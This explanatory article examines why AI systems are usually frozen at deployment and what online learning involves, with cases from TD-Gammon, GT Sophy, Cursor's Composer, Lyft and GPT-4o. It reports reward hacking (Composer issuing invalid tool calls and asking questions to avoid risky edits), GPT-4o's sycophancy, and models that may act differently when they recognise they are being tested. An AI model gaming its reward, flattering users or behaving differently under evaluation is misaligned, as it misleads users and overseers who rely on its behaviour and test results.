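# Why AI systems are usually frozen at deployment, and how they fare among decision makers they were not trained with

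## What is fixed when an AI system is deployed

Most AI systems learn only before they are released. During training, a computer adjusts the system's internal numbers over days or months until it behaves well enough for the job. The developer then releases the system with those numbers fixed, so it does not learn from later experience, such as a chatbot's conversations with users or a game-playing program's losses. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this the train-then-fix paradigm and argue that the field should move away from it.

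A system's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. In a neural network, which consists of simple connected units, each connection has a number called its *weight*, and the weights together determine the policy. *Freezing* a system means that its weights stop changing at or before deployment and stay fixed until a new version is released. Under *online learning*, the system keeps updating its weights from live use, as happens in a few commercial products. *Retraining* means that the developer trains a new fixed version on newer data and replaces the old one with it.

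### Four game players

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, is small enough to show what training changes. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a network that takes in a board position and puts out an estimate of how the game will end. After each move of a training game, a formula nudges the weights:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over the moves k = 1 to t

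Here w is the weights, Y(t) is the estimate at move t, and ∇Y(k) is the direction in which a change of weights would raise the estimate at move k. If the estimate rises after a move, the formula changes the weights to raise the earlier estimates. The constant α sets the size of the step, and λ sets how quickly the correction shrinks for earlier moves. At the end of the game, the true result replaces Y(t+1).

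The resulting policy scores every legal move and plays the one with the best estimate. During training the network chose the moves for both sides. This is *self-play*, the training of a policy against, or together with, copies of itself. Tesauro used it from the first game, when the weights were random and a game could last several thousand moves (people usually need fifty or sixty). One network that started with no knowledge of backgammon strategy reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games.

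TD-Gammon was frozen when it played against people, according to Behdin and colleagues. Its results improved between versions. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games with leading players in late 1991, version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. Version 2.0 had far more training than 1.0 and also looked two half-moves ahead. Tesauro had also added a formula for doubling the stakes, which played no part in training, so the program that people faced was more than a set of weights.

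DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, on human expert games and then by self-play (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). During a game, one network proposed moves, another judged positions, and a search procedure tried out continuations. The search ran anew for each move but did not change the networks' weights. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, winning 5–0 against the European champion Fan Hui. A later version beat Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. Okun reported from the 2017 match against Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, that the developers had trained the version that won the opening game only on self-play games of earlier versions.

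It is harder to say when OpenAI Five was frozen. The system played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines its policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions, with about 159 million weights. In training it played its latest self in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. The game's publisher kept changing the rules and the developers kept changing the training code, so about every two weeks they converted the old weights to fit the new set-up and continued training. They moved to a new release of the game only eight days before OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, on 13 April 2019. The public could play it from 18 to 21 April, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting games that the humans abandoned as wins. The training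 run ended on 22 April, after the public games had closed. Even so, Behdin and colleagues list OpenAI Five among the systems whose developers held the policy fixed after deployment. That would be consistent with a saved copy playing the public while training continued elsewhere.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of how a developer decides what to freeze. It describes GT Sophy, which drives cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. The developers rewarded GT Sophy for progress along the track and for passing other cars, and penalised it for collisions and leaving the road. On 2 July 2021, four of the best human drivers beat four copies of it by 86 points to 70. The developers then enlarged the network and changed the training and the mix of opponents, and the new version won the rematch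 on 21 October by 104 points to 52.

Even after training had stopped bringing overall gains, the policy kept fluctuating, so a later copy might overtake slightly better but take a chicane slightly worse. To choose a stopping point, the developers saved copies at regular intervals and raced them against other AI drivers. A committee reviewed the scores and videos, the remaining copies competed in a tournament, and human test drivers gave their opinion of the finalists. A descendant, Sophy 2.1, now races people in Gran Turismo 7, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classes it as a specialist policy.

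### The same cycle in a language model

The language models behind ChatGPT or Claude go through similar stages. In a language model, the policy takes the text so far and gives probabilities for what comes next. The weights start at random values, and pretraining adjusts them using a very large amount of text. Developers often adjust them further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to steer it towards the behaviour the developer wants. All of this training happens in large blocks before release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, gives the example that telling a released model it did a good job does not change its weights.

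The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant. If its training ended in January, the assistant has no information about a software library released in March. A user can correct the same mistake a hundred times and see it again the next day. The developer may collect such corrections, train a second version on them, evaluate that version and release it. Users can therefore influence the weights only later, when the developer trains a new version. Behdin and colleagues say that most providers of language models release new ones every few months.

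Statements from 2026 still describe this as normal. In January the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale, in which weights keep changing in service, had not arrived for frontier models and was still some way off. In March Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) wrote in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that human experts have to rebuild them from new data when their surroundings change. Some people at the laboratories expected this to change soon. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a particular product's weights change in service because, as the Oxford initiative acknowledges, developers disclose little about how often they update the models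 they serve.

### What can still change

A system with frozen weights can behave quite differently from one day to the next. Its policy is a function, and freezing the weights fixes that function but not its inputs. OpenAI Five's policy took the history of the game as input, so it could respond differently to the same position after a different opening. A language model's input is the *context*, which consists of the user's request, the conversation so far, the developer's standing instructions and any attached documents. With different instructions, the same weights may produce a terse legal assistant or a chatty tutor.

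Memory works through the same channel. When Claude appears to remember a user, Transformer explains, it is drawing on notes from earlier chats stored in a separate database, and its weights have not changed. A web search likewise adds new text to the model's input without changing the weights. Tools go a little further, since a developer who connects a model to a calendar or a payment system changes what its outputs can do. The distinction matters in practice because the owner of a harmful stored document can delete it, whereas the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

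Developers can also switch between frozen policies. In the October race on the Sarthe circuit, GT Sophy used one policy for the crowded start and changed to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. Wurman and colleagues had set the switch beforehand, though a driver alongside might have thought the car was growing bolder as it learned how its opponents drove.

A popular technique called low-rank adaptation leaves a large model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, for instance to suit one company's needs. Under the definitions used here, the result counts as a new version, even though most of its weights are old.

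### Why it can be reasonable to stop

Researchers usually pose these problems as *Markov decision processes*, and this gives one reason for freezing. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P and a reward function R. At each step the system is in a state s and takes an action a. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the reward is R(s, a). For GT Sophy, the state includes the car's speed, the load on its tyres, the road ahead and the cars nearby, and the policy sets the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second.

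The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward for every step of delay. Wurman and colleagues set it at 0.9896, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 35% of an immediate one. Write V(s) for the most that any policy can expect to collect from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

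V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], summed over the possible next states s′

This equation does not depend on the date. If P and R do not change, the environment is *stationary*, and the best action in a given state is always the same. Further learning cannot improve a policy that already takes the best action in every state. It therefore makes sense to find such a policy, stop learning, and use it for as long as the problem lasts.

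This argument holds only if training found the optimum and P and R do not change afterwards. Behdin and colleagues grant that some systems meet these conditions, such as a checkers engine that has provably solved the game. OpenAI Five did not meet them. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game. Within two months it was winning more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when they stopped the run. GT Sophy also had visible faults, such as overtaking so early on a straight that the other car had room to pass it back. Developers who freeze a system of this kind are judging that its policy is good enough and that the world will stay close enough to the *training environment*, the data, simulator or tasks against which they optimised it.

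Behdin and colleagues think the world usually will not stay the same after deployment. They describe a frozen policy whose performance declines until people no longer accept it. The developer then retrains it, and the decline begins again. In their small demonstration, the joint of a simulated pendulum slowly rusts. The fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while a policy that keeps learning copes. Rust changes the physics, but P can also change because someone else starts choosing differently.

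### Two drivers at a merge

A small game makes this precise. Two drivers reach a merge at the same moment, and each must choose whether to go or yield before seeing the other's choice. Each entry lists the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second driver goes | Second driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| First driver goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| First driver yields | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is the policy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Here the best response is to yield if the other driver goes, since 0 beats −10, and to go if the other driver yields, since 1 beats 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. In two of this game's equilibria, one driver goes and the other yields. In a third, both act at random. If the other driver goes with probability q, going earns on average (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q,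 while yielding always earns 0. The two are equal when q is 1/11, so if both drivers go with that probability, neither can gain by changing policy.

Equilibrium is a property of a pair of strategies. A driver who always goes is playing one half of an equilibrium, but when two such drivers meet, each gets −10.

Suppose a developer trains a driving policy in a simulator where the other car goes one time in twenty. For the policy, this is a Markov decision process with a single state, and the other driver's behavior is part of the probabilities. Going earns 0.45 on average, so the policy learns to always go. The developer freezes it, then deploys it in a city where other drivers go one time in five. Going now earns −1.2 on average, while yielding would still earn 0. The payoffs and the weights have not changed, and the policy is still optimal in the simulator.

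The drivers of that city are *unmodelled decision makers*. A *co-player* is any other person, organisation or AI system whose choices affect the outcome. An unmodelled decision maker is a co-player encountered in deployment who makes choices in a way that the training environment did not represent. A driver who is new to the policy but goes one time in twenty, like the simulated drivers, is not an unmodelled decision maker and poses no new problem for the policy.

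While training GT Sophy, Wurman and colleagues found that a policy that had raced only against its copies was ill-prepared for the way people brake. A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the AI would. The copies did not do this, so the policy was liable to run into the back of the human's car and take a penalty. To address this, the developers added agents from earlier experiments and the game's own slower built-in drivers to its training opponents before freezing it.

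## Learning from live use, and why it is rare

Before release, GT Sophy's developers had to guess how human drivers would brake. A system that kept learning after release could find this out from the drivers. Few commercial systems learn this way, because a live update has several steps and each can go wrong.

### One update, step by step

Cursor Tab is one of the few AI systems that learn from live use. It is part of Cursor, a program for writing software, and after every keystroke or cursor movement it predicts what the programmer will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to these suggestions. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which actions earn numerical rewards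 and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

In each update, the system acts and the developer's software records how users respond. A training program uses these records to estimate the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the average reward fastest. It then moves the weights a little in that direction. The developer gives users the system with its new weights, and their responses supply the data for the next update.

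Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

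The training program estimates the gradient with this formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ is the weights, J is the average reward, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, which for Cursor Tab is the state of the user's code. E is an average over the states that come up and the actions that the policy itself takes in them. ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely. The update therefore makes an accepted suggestion more likely and a rejected one less likely.

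In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy new weights and collect the data for the next step. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. The process counts as online learning here because the updates come from live use and are made routinely while the product is in service. The weights do stay fixed between rollouts, so one could also call it very fast retraining.

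### Exploration has a price

The formula updates the policy using only the actions the policy takes. Suppose programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, and the policy shows it with probability x. If one weight controls x through the usual logistic curve, the expected gradient for that weight is x(1 − x)(0.40 − 0.25). When x is 0.5, the gradient is 0.0375. When x is 0.01, it is about 0.0015, or 25 times smaller. A policy that rarely shows a good kind of suggestion will therefore take a long time to learn to show it more often. To prevent this, the policy has to keep trying actions that currently look inferior, and users see worse suggestions when those actions really are inferior.

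Trying an action to learn from it may briefly distract the user of a code editor, but in the merging game of the previous section it can cause a crash. Suppose a policy has learned to yield in the city where other drivers go one time in five. Yielding earns 0 whatever the other driver does, so the policy can't tell from its reward whether the city's drivers have since become more cautious. If it goes in one merge out of fifty to find out, it will collide about once in every 250 merges. Recording what the other driver did would be a safer way to learn, but the designer has to have thought of it. Developers use simulators largely so that such crashes happen there.

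### Feedback can be late, missing or misleading

Some systems get little feedback after deployment. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. In the factory, instruments can score everything it does, but in a home the feedback is sporadic, and a worn sensor may give false readings.

Cursor has since extended its method to Composer, an AI agent that edits code and runs commands at a programmer's request. Feedback on Composer takes longer to arrive. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company could release new weights for it as often as every five hours. Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. The developers expect longer delays as agents take on bigger tasks in the background, because users may check in only every few hours. They also expect that feedback to be clearer, because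 users will be judging a finished result.

Missing feedback caused Composer more trouble than slow feedback did. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls, which must be correctly formed. At first, the developers discarded any example with an invalid call. A failed attempt at a hard task earned a negative reward but an invalid call earned nothing, so training favoured invalid calls on tasks that Composer would probably fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. They then had a similar problem with editing. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower its score but a clarifying question could not. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking questions, and it edited less and less until the developers noticed and changed the reward. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means that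 the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the developer meant the reward to measure.

Users can also mislead a system with honest feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so the thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy.

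Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

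This was a batch update, in which OpenAI trained a new version, evaluated it and released it with fixed weights, as it had with earlier updates to GPT-4o. The episode was therefore not a failure of online learning, but it is evidence about the feedback step, because an online system would use the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An online system would also leave people less time to act on the kind of unease that OpenAI later wished it had heeded.

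Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is the usual cautionary tale about learning from the public. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Microsoft shut Tay down about 16 hours after its release because it was posting offensive messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users, but PCWorld noted that he did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it kept the phrases for later use.

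A program can repeat or store a phrase without any change to its weights. Tay therefore shows that hostile users can corrupt a system that reuses what they say, but not whether anything like the update loop was at fault. The same worry applies to systems that update their weights. Transformer remarks that malicious users could easily make a language model racist if it updated on every piece of user feedback.

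### Old data can push new weights the wrong way

The gradient formula averages over actions that the current policy takes. Once the weights change, the stored records come from a different policy, and using them as if the current policy had produced them can reverse the direction of the update.

Suppose Cursor Tab can make one of two suggestions, A or B, at some point in the code. Programmers would accept A 75% of the time and B 65% of the time, so under Jain's simplified reward A earns 0.50 on average and B earns 0.40. The old policy suggested A 10% of the time, and after an update the new policy suggests each half the time. A single weight controls how likely A is. For the new policy, ∇ log π is +0.5 when it suggests A and −0.5 when it suggests B.

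With fresh data, the estimated gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.40, or +0.025, so the next update makes A more likely. With the old data, it is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.40, or −0.155, so the update makes A less likely, only because the old policy rarely tried it. Statistical reweighting can correct this bias, but the estimate becomes noisier the more the two policies differ.

This is why Cursor's short cycle matters. The company wants the model in training to have the same weights, or nearly the same, as the model that generated the data. Even then the signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to see any progress. One update of Composer draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A product with only a few thousand users would probably need far longer than five hours to collect that much.

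### Learning one thing can damage another

A neural network spreads what it has learned over many shared weights, so a change that improves one response can spoil others. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. They first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and it still occurs in large language models.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured it by training Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download, on 20 invented facts, one after another. A typical fact was that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a low-rank adapter, the small set of extra weights described in the previous section, and merged it into the model before starting on the next. After the twentieth, they asked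 the model about the first nineteen. The questions were new to the model, and some required it to use a fact as well as recite it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

The result depended heavily on the training data. When the experimenters taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the final model answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, such as paraphrases, questions with answers and short scenarios, it answered 46% correctly. The experimenters also tried *distillation*, which here means training the model to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. Three versions of this scored between 13% and 31%. On a second set of invented facts, the model scored 2.9% with repeated statements and 36.8% with varied examples. The original model answered 91% of questions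 correctly when it had the relevant fact in its prompt, though under a more lenient marking scheme.

A further experiment tested whether a model remembers a fact because of how it learned that fact or because of what it learns next. The experimenters taught each of 24 facts separately, followed each with the same ten other facts, and then tested the model on the first fact.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts taught by repeated statements | Ten later facts taught by varied examples |
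|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model could still use the first fact depended on the later training, and the way it had learned the fact made no clear difference. If a system learns from live use, its developer therefore cannot ensure at the time of learning that a lesson will last, because that depends on data that users have not yet produced.

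The model also got worse at tasks unrelated to the invented facts. After twenty rounds with varied examples, the better of the two kinds of training data, its average score on 100 items testing mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

The model may retain some of the facts it appears to forget but fail to retrieve them. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. It still gave the original statement a higher probability than it had before training, and in the median case 69% of the initial rise in log-probability remained. About two thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues treat this evidence as indirect because they did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

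Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to products. The facts mostly contradicted what the model already knew, and training on repeated statements moved the weights further than training on varied examples did, which may account for part of the difference. The experimenters also taught one fact at a time, whereas a batch from Cursor Tab covers whatever came up in millions of requests. Developers often mix old material with new to limit forgetting, and a broad batch may have some of the same effect.

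A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Dohare (2023) demonstrated this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then two others, and so on through 2,000 tasks. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs. The experimenters drew the pairs at random, so the later tasks were not systematically harder. The decline also cannot be explained by the final layer losing plasticity, because *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the original design reset that layer for every task.

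There are partial remedies. Dohare found a penalty on large weights helped a good deal, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. A new method, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of little-used units after each example and appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, instead confines the changes to a small memory module. The module updates its own weights when something surprising happens, and the main model stays frozen.

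### Serving the new weights

An update can look right in training and still make the product worse. Cursor therefore tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, as part of the five-hour cycle. The tests can only catch regressions that somebody thought to test for, which was OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o. Frequent updates also mean that test results soon apply to a version no longer in use.

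If a faulty version does get deployed, it generates the data used to train its successor. When Composer edited less, for example, the next batch contained fewer edits to learn from. To break this loop, monitoring has to track quantities that the reward leaves out.

### What the working cases have in common

Cursor reports that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which the reward encouraged. Jain does not compare the new model with one that learned from a large stored set of responses and then stopped learning, so the figures do not show how much of the gain depended on the rapid cycle.

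Composer's gains were smaller. In a live comparison, the share of its edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The American ride-hailing company Lyft turned to live learning because its market had become hard to predict. The pandemic cut demand sharply in early 2020, and riders and drivers later returned at different rates in different places. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the matching system that Lyft developed in response and launched in all its markets in 2021. Every few seconds, the system matches waiting riders with available drivers to maximize the total value of the matches. A match's value depends on the fare and on where the trip will leave the driver, since some districts offer much better prospects than others.

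For this purpose the system keeps an estimate V(s) of what a driver in state s can expect to earn over the next few hours. The state includes the place, the time and local supply and demand. After a match, the system corrects its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the fare, s′ is the state at the destination, d is the length of the trip, γ is the discount factor and α is the step size. TD-Gammon used the same kind of correction, but Lyft's version uses real fares. Suppose a driver's current state has an estimated value of $225, and a trip pays $45 and ends in a state worth $200. Ignoring the discount, the term in brackets is $20, so if α is 0.1 the estimate rises to $227. If the driver sits idle, r is 0 and the estimate falls slightly. In Miami, the estimates rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand grew and drivers were scarce, and returned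 to it a few days later.

For this, Lyft adds up stored numbers for features such as district, time of day and vehicle type, and each trip changes only the numbers that apply to it. The developers did not use a neural network because they considered deep networks too opaque for so critical a component. Their design should also limit forgetting, since a trip in Miami does not change the numbers for Oakland's districts.

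Lyft could not test the system on only half of its users, because the drivers it moved would also have served the other half. The company instead switched it on and off for everyone in each region over about a month. The market took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so each period had to last more than four hours. With the new system on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and riders cancelled 3% less often. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the gain at more than $30 million in revenue a year.

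The $30 million figure combines the gains from looking ahead and from updating V during live use. Lyft compared the new system with its existing algorithm, which did not look ahead in this way, and did not test a frozen copy of V. Azagirre and colleagues mention earlier ride-hailing systems that learned such values from historical data and then left them unchanged for perhaps a week. A trial against one of those would show what the live updates add. Lyft's result shows that a large firm can run such a loop profitably, but it is much less informative about how much is lost by freezing.

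All these products get feedback quickly. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds, and Lyft knows the fare and destination as soon as it makes a match. Mistakes also do little harm, since a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion and a poor match means a longer wait. Both companies have enormous numbers of interactions and can experiment on their live service. Composer fits these conditions less well, because an agent that runs commands can do more harm than a suggested line of code can.

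A bank deciding on loans has almost none of these advantages. It waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Azagirre and colleagues say that online reinforcement learning is still mostly confined to games, simulations and fairly low-risk uses, partly because people find it hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself.

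### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues argue against freezing a system of limited capacity that still receives a usable reward signal after release, a setting they call *measurable deployment*.

1. The system continues to receive a reward signal that shows how well it is doing.
2. No policy that it can reach, given its capacity, data and computing time, is optimal for everything it will meet.
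3. A system in this position does better if it keeps using the signal than if it settles on any one policy.
4. Therefore the best system never stops learning.

The second premise is plausible for most of these systems. Behdin and colleagues list four ways in which the world departs from what a system learned in training: the system's own actions change its surroundings, outside conditions shift, its owners change their goals, and situations come up that nobody has seen before. Lyft faces at least three of these on an ordinary weekend, while the checkers engine of the previous section faces none.

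However, the third premise does not follow from the second. A counterexample is a thermostat that can hold only one setting, in a place where warm and cold days come at random. Its best setting is not optimal, because a device that could sense the weather would do better. But once the thermostat has found that setting, any further change makes it worse on average, so it should stop learning even though no policy it can reach is optimal.

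If warm days come in runs, a thermostat that keeps adjusting to recent days can beat every fixed setting, even if the overall proportion of warm days never changes. Behdin and colleagues cite a similar result, in which continual tracking outperformed convergence in a stationary environment because the learner could not observe everything that mattered. So the premise holds when the world has patterns over time that the policy cannot represent but its updates can follow. That is probably common, but a developer has to check it in each case.

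The premise holds under favourable conditions in the rusting pendulum experiment from the previous section. A learner must swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there, using seven levels of torque. It observes the rod's position and speed, and after each step it receives a penalty that shrinks as the rod becomes more upright and steady. In the rusting version, friction at the joint grows roughly with the square of time. The learner updates its policy throughout a single run of 250,000 steps, while the experimenters save a copy every 30,000 steps and run the copies without updates. The copies do as well as the converged learner when the joint does not rust. With a rusting joint, they lack the torque to recover the rod, while the learner stays close to its best performance. This pattern held across 30 runs.

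This set-up lacks almost everything that makes live learning hard. The reward is exact and arrives at every step, and a bad torque does no harm. The learner's value function is linear, so the experiment does not test whether a deep network would have kept its plasticity. The frozen copies also do not receive friction as an input, so they cannot detect that the joint has changed. A frozen policy that could infer the friction from the rod's recent motion might also have coped.

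The first premise is the weakest part of the argument in practice. Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to reward signals that a developer can trust, such as click-through rates, revenue and the acceptance of suggestions. These signals reliably measure clicks, revenue and acceptance, but a developer may not learn until weeks later whether an accepted suggestion put a bug into the program.

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about this than the record seems to warrant. They acknowledge that live training gives a policy more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated benchmark and that each hack works like a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model. With Composer's broken tool calls, the reward did not measure what users wanted, and the developers could see the difference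 and fix it. But users in the GPT-4o trial appeared to like the version that OpenAI withdrew days later, so their approval was part of the faulty signal and could not serve as a check on it.

A signal can also be trustworthy for one policy but not for another. Discarding invalid tool calls may have seemed harmless while they were occasional accidents, and it became a loophole only because training made them more frequent. To rely on the first premise, a developer needs confidence in the reward for every policy the learning might reach, including those nobody has seen yet. That is a much stronger requirement than a metric that tracks quality today.

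Even if all the premises hold, "best" in this argument means best at earning reward, and a developer also has to consider the cost of computing and monitoring and the harm done by experiments. Behdin and colleagues allow for some of this in practice by suggesting live learning where feedback continues, performance declines without intervention, and periodic retraining is too costly, slow or ineffective. Many products would not meet the last condition, because a new version every few months is good enough.

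On safety, they reply that fixed policies also become unsafe as the world changes, and that somebody then has to step in. This is a fair point about unmonitored policies, but it is less persuasive when a developer watches a fixed policy and can replace it. They also advise practitioners to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly, so their proposal would still require a developer to build and test at least one fixed policy.

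## Why testing, approval and operation favour a fixed system

Developers and outside evaluators test a model before release to predict how it will behave in use. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an evaluator usually receives a model, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then deploys that model. The report describes the model people use because the model does not change between testing and deployment.

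The failure rate that a test tries to estimate depends on the model and on how people use it:

F(M, D) = Σ D(x) · f(M, x), summed over the possible inputs x

Here D(x) is the share of use that consists of input x, and f(M, x) is the probability that M fails on x. Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 inputs at random from D and M fails on none of them. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that M's failure rate is below 0.1%.

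A weight update replaces M with a slightly different model, whose failure rate nobody has measured. If the evaluator knew that no update could add more than 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, the old test would still support a weaker claim. If M were updated every five hours, as Composer is, it would change 144 times in a month, and the evaluator could then promise only a failure rate below 1.54%. The true rate may have stayed the same or fallen, but the old test can't show that. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know how much an update could add. The Oxford initiative says that such an evaluation has a half-life, but doesn't estimate its length.

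The initiative's hypothetical coding assistant shows how a model could drift without any attack. At release, it refuses to write malware. Some users object that they are security professionals who need the code for legitimate testing, and many are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gradually learns to give in when people object. It may also become better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it. Later learning can also undo the training that made it refuse.

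### Why testing again is not enough

Testing every new version with 3,000 fresh inputs would take 432,000 tests a month. A computer could run and mark them if the right answers are easy to check. Repeating a test for every version is much less practical when the test is whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because experts have to probe the model with increasingly sophisticated requests and judge its responses.

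A learning system may also learn from the test. If the evaluator's conversations feed into the next update, the model can improve on those questions and similar ones without improving elsewhere, and its next score will be too high. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model might learn to recognise formal, systematic questioning and behave more cautiously in response. The test results would then not show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

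An evaluator can prevent the first problem by testing a saved copy whose weights do not update. The result is valid for that copy, but the live model will have changed by the time a team of experts finishes its report. For the report to apply to the system people use, the developer has to deploy the tested copy, which means freezing the system.

### What regulators allow to change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The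 guidance also explains which modifications still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

For instance, the manufacturer of a program that reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. The plan could name the sources of the images, a set of test cases kept out of training, and the minimum accuracy a new version must reach. Such a plan suits a series of fixed versions well, but is harder to write for a program that learns from whatever hospitals send it, because the manufacturer has to describe changes that depend on future data.

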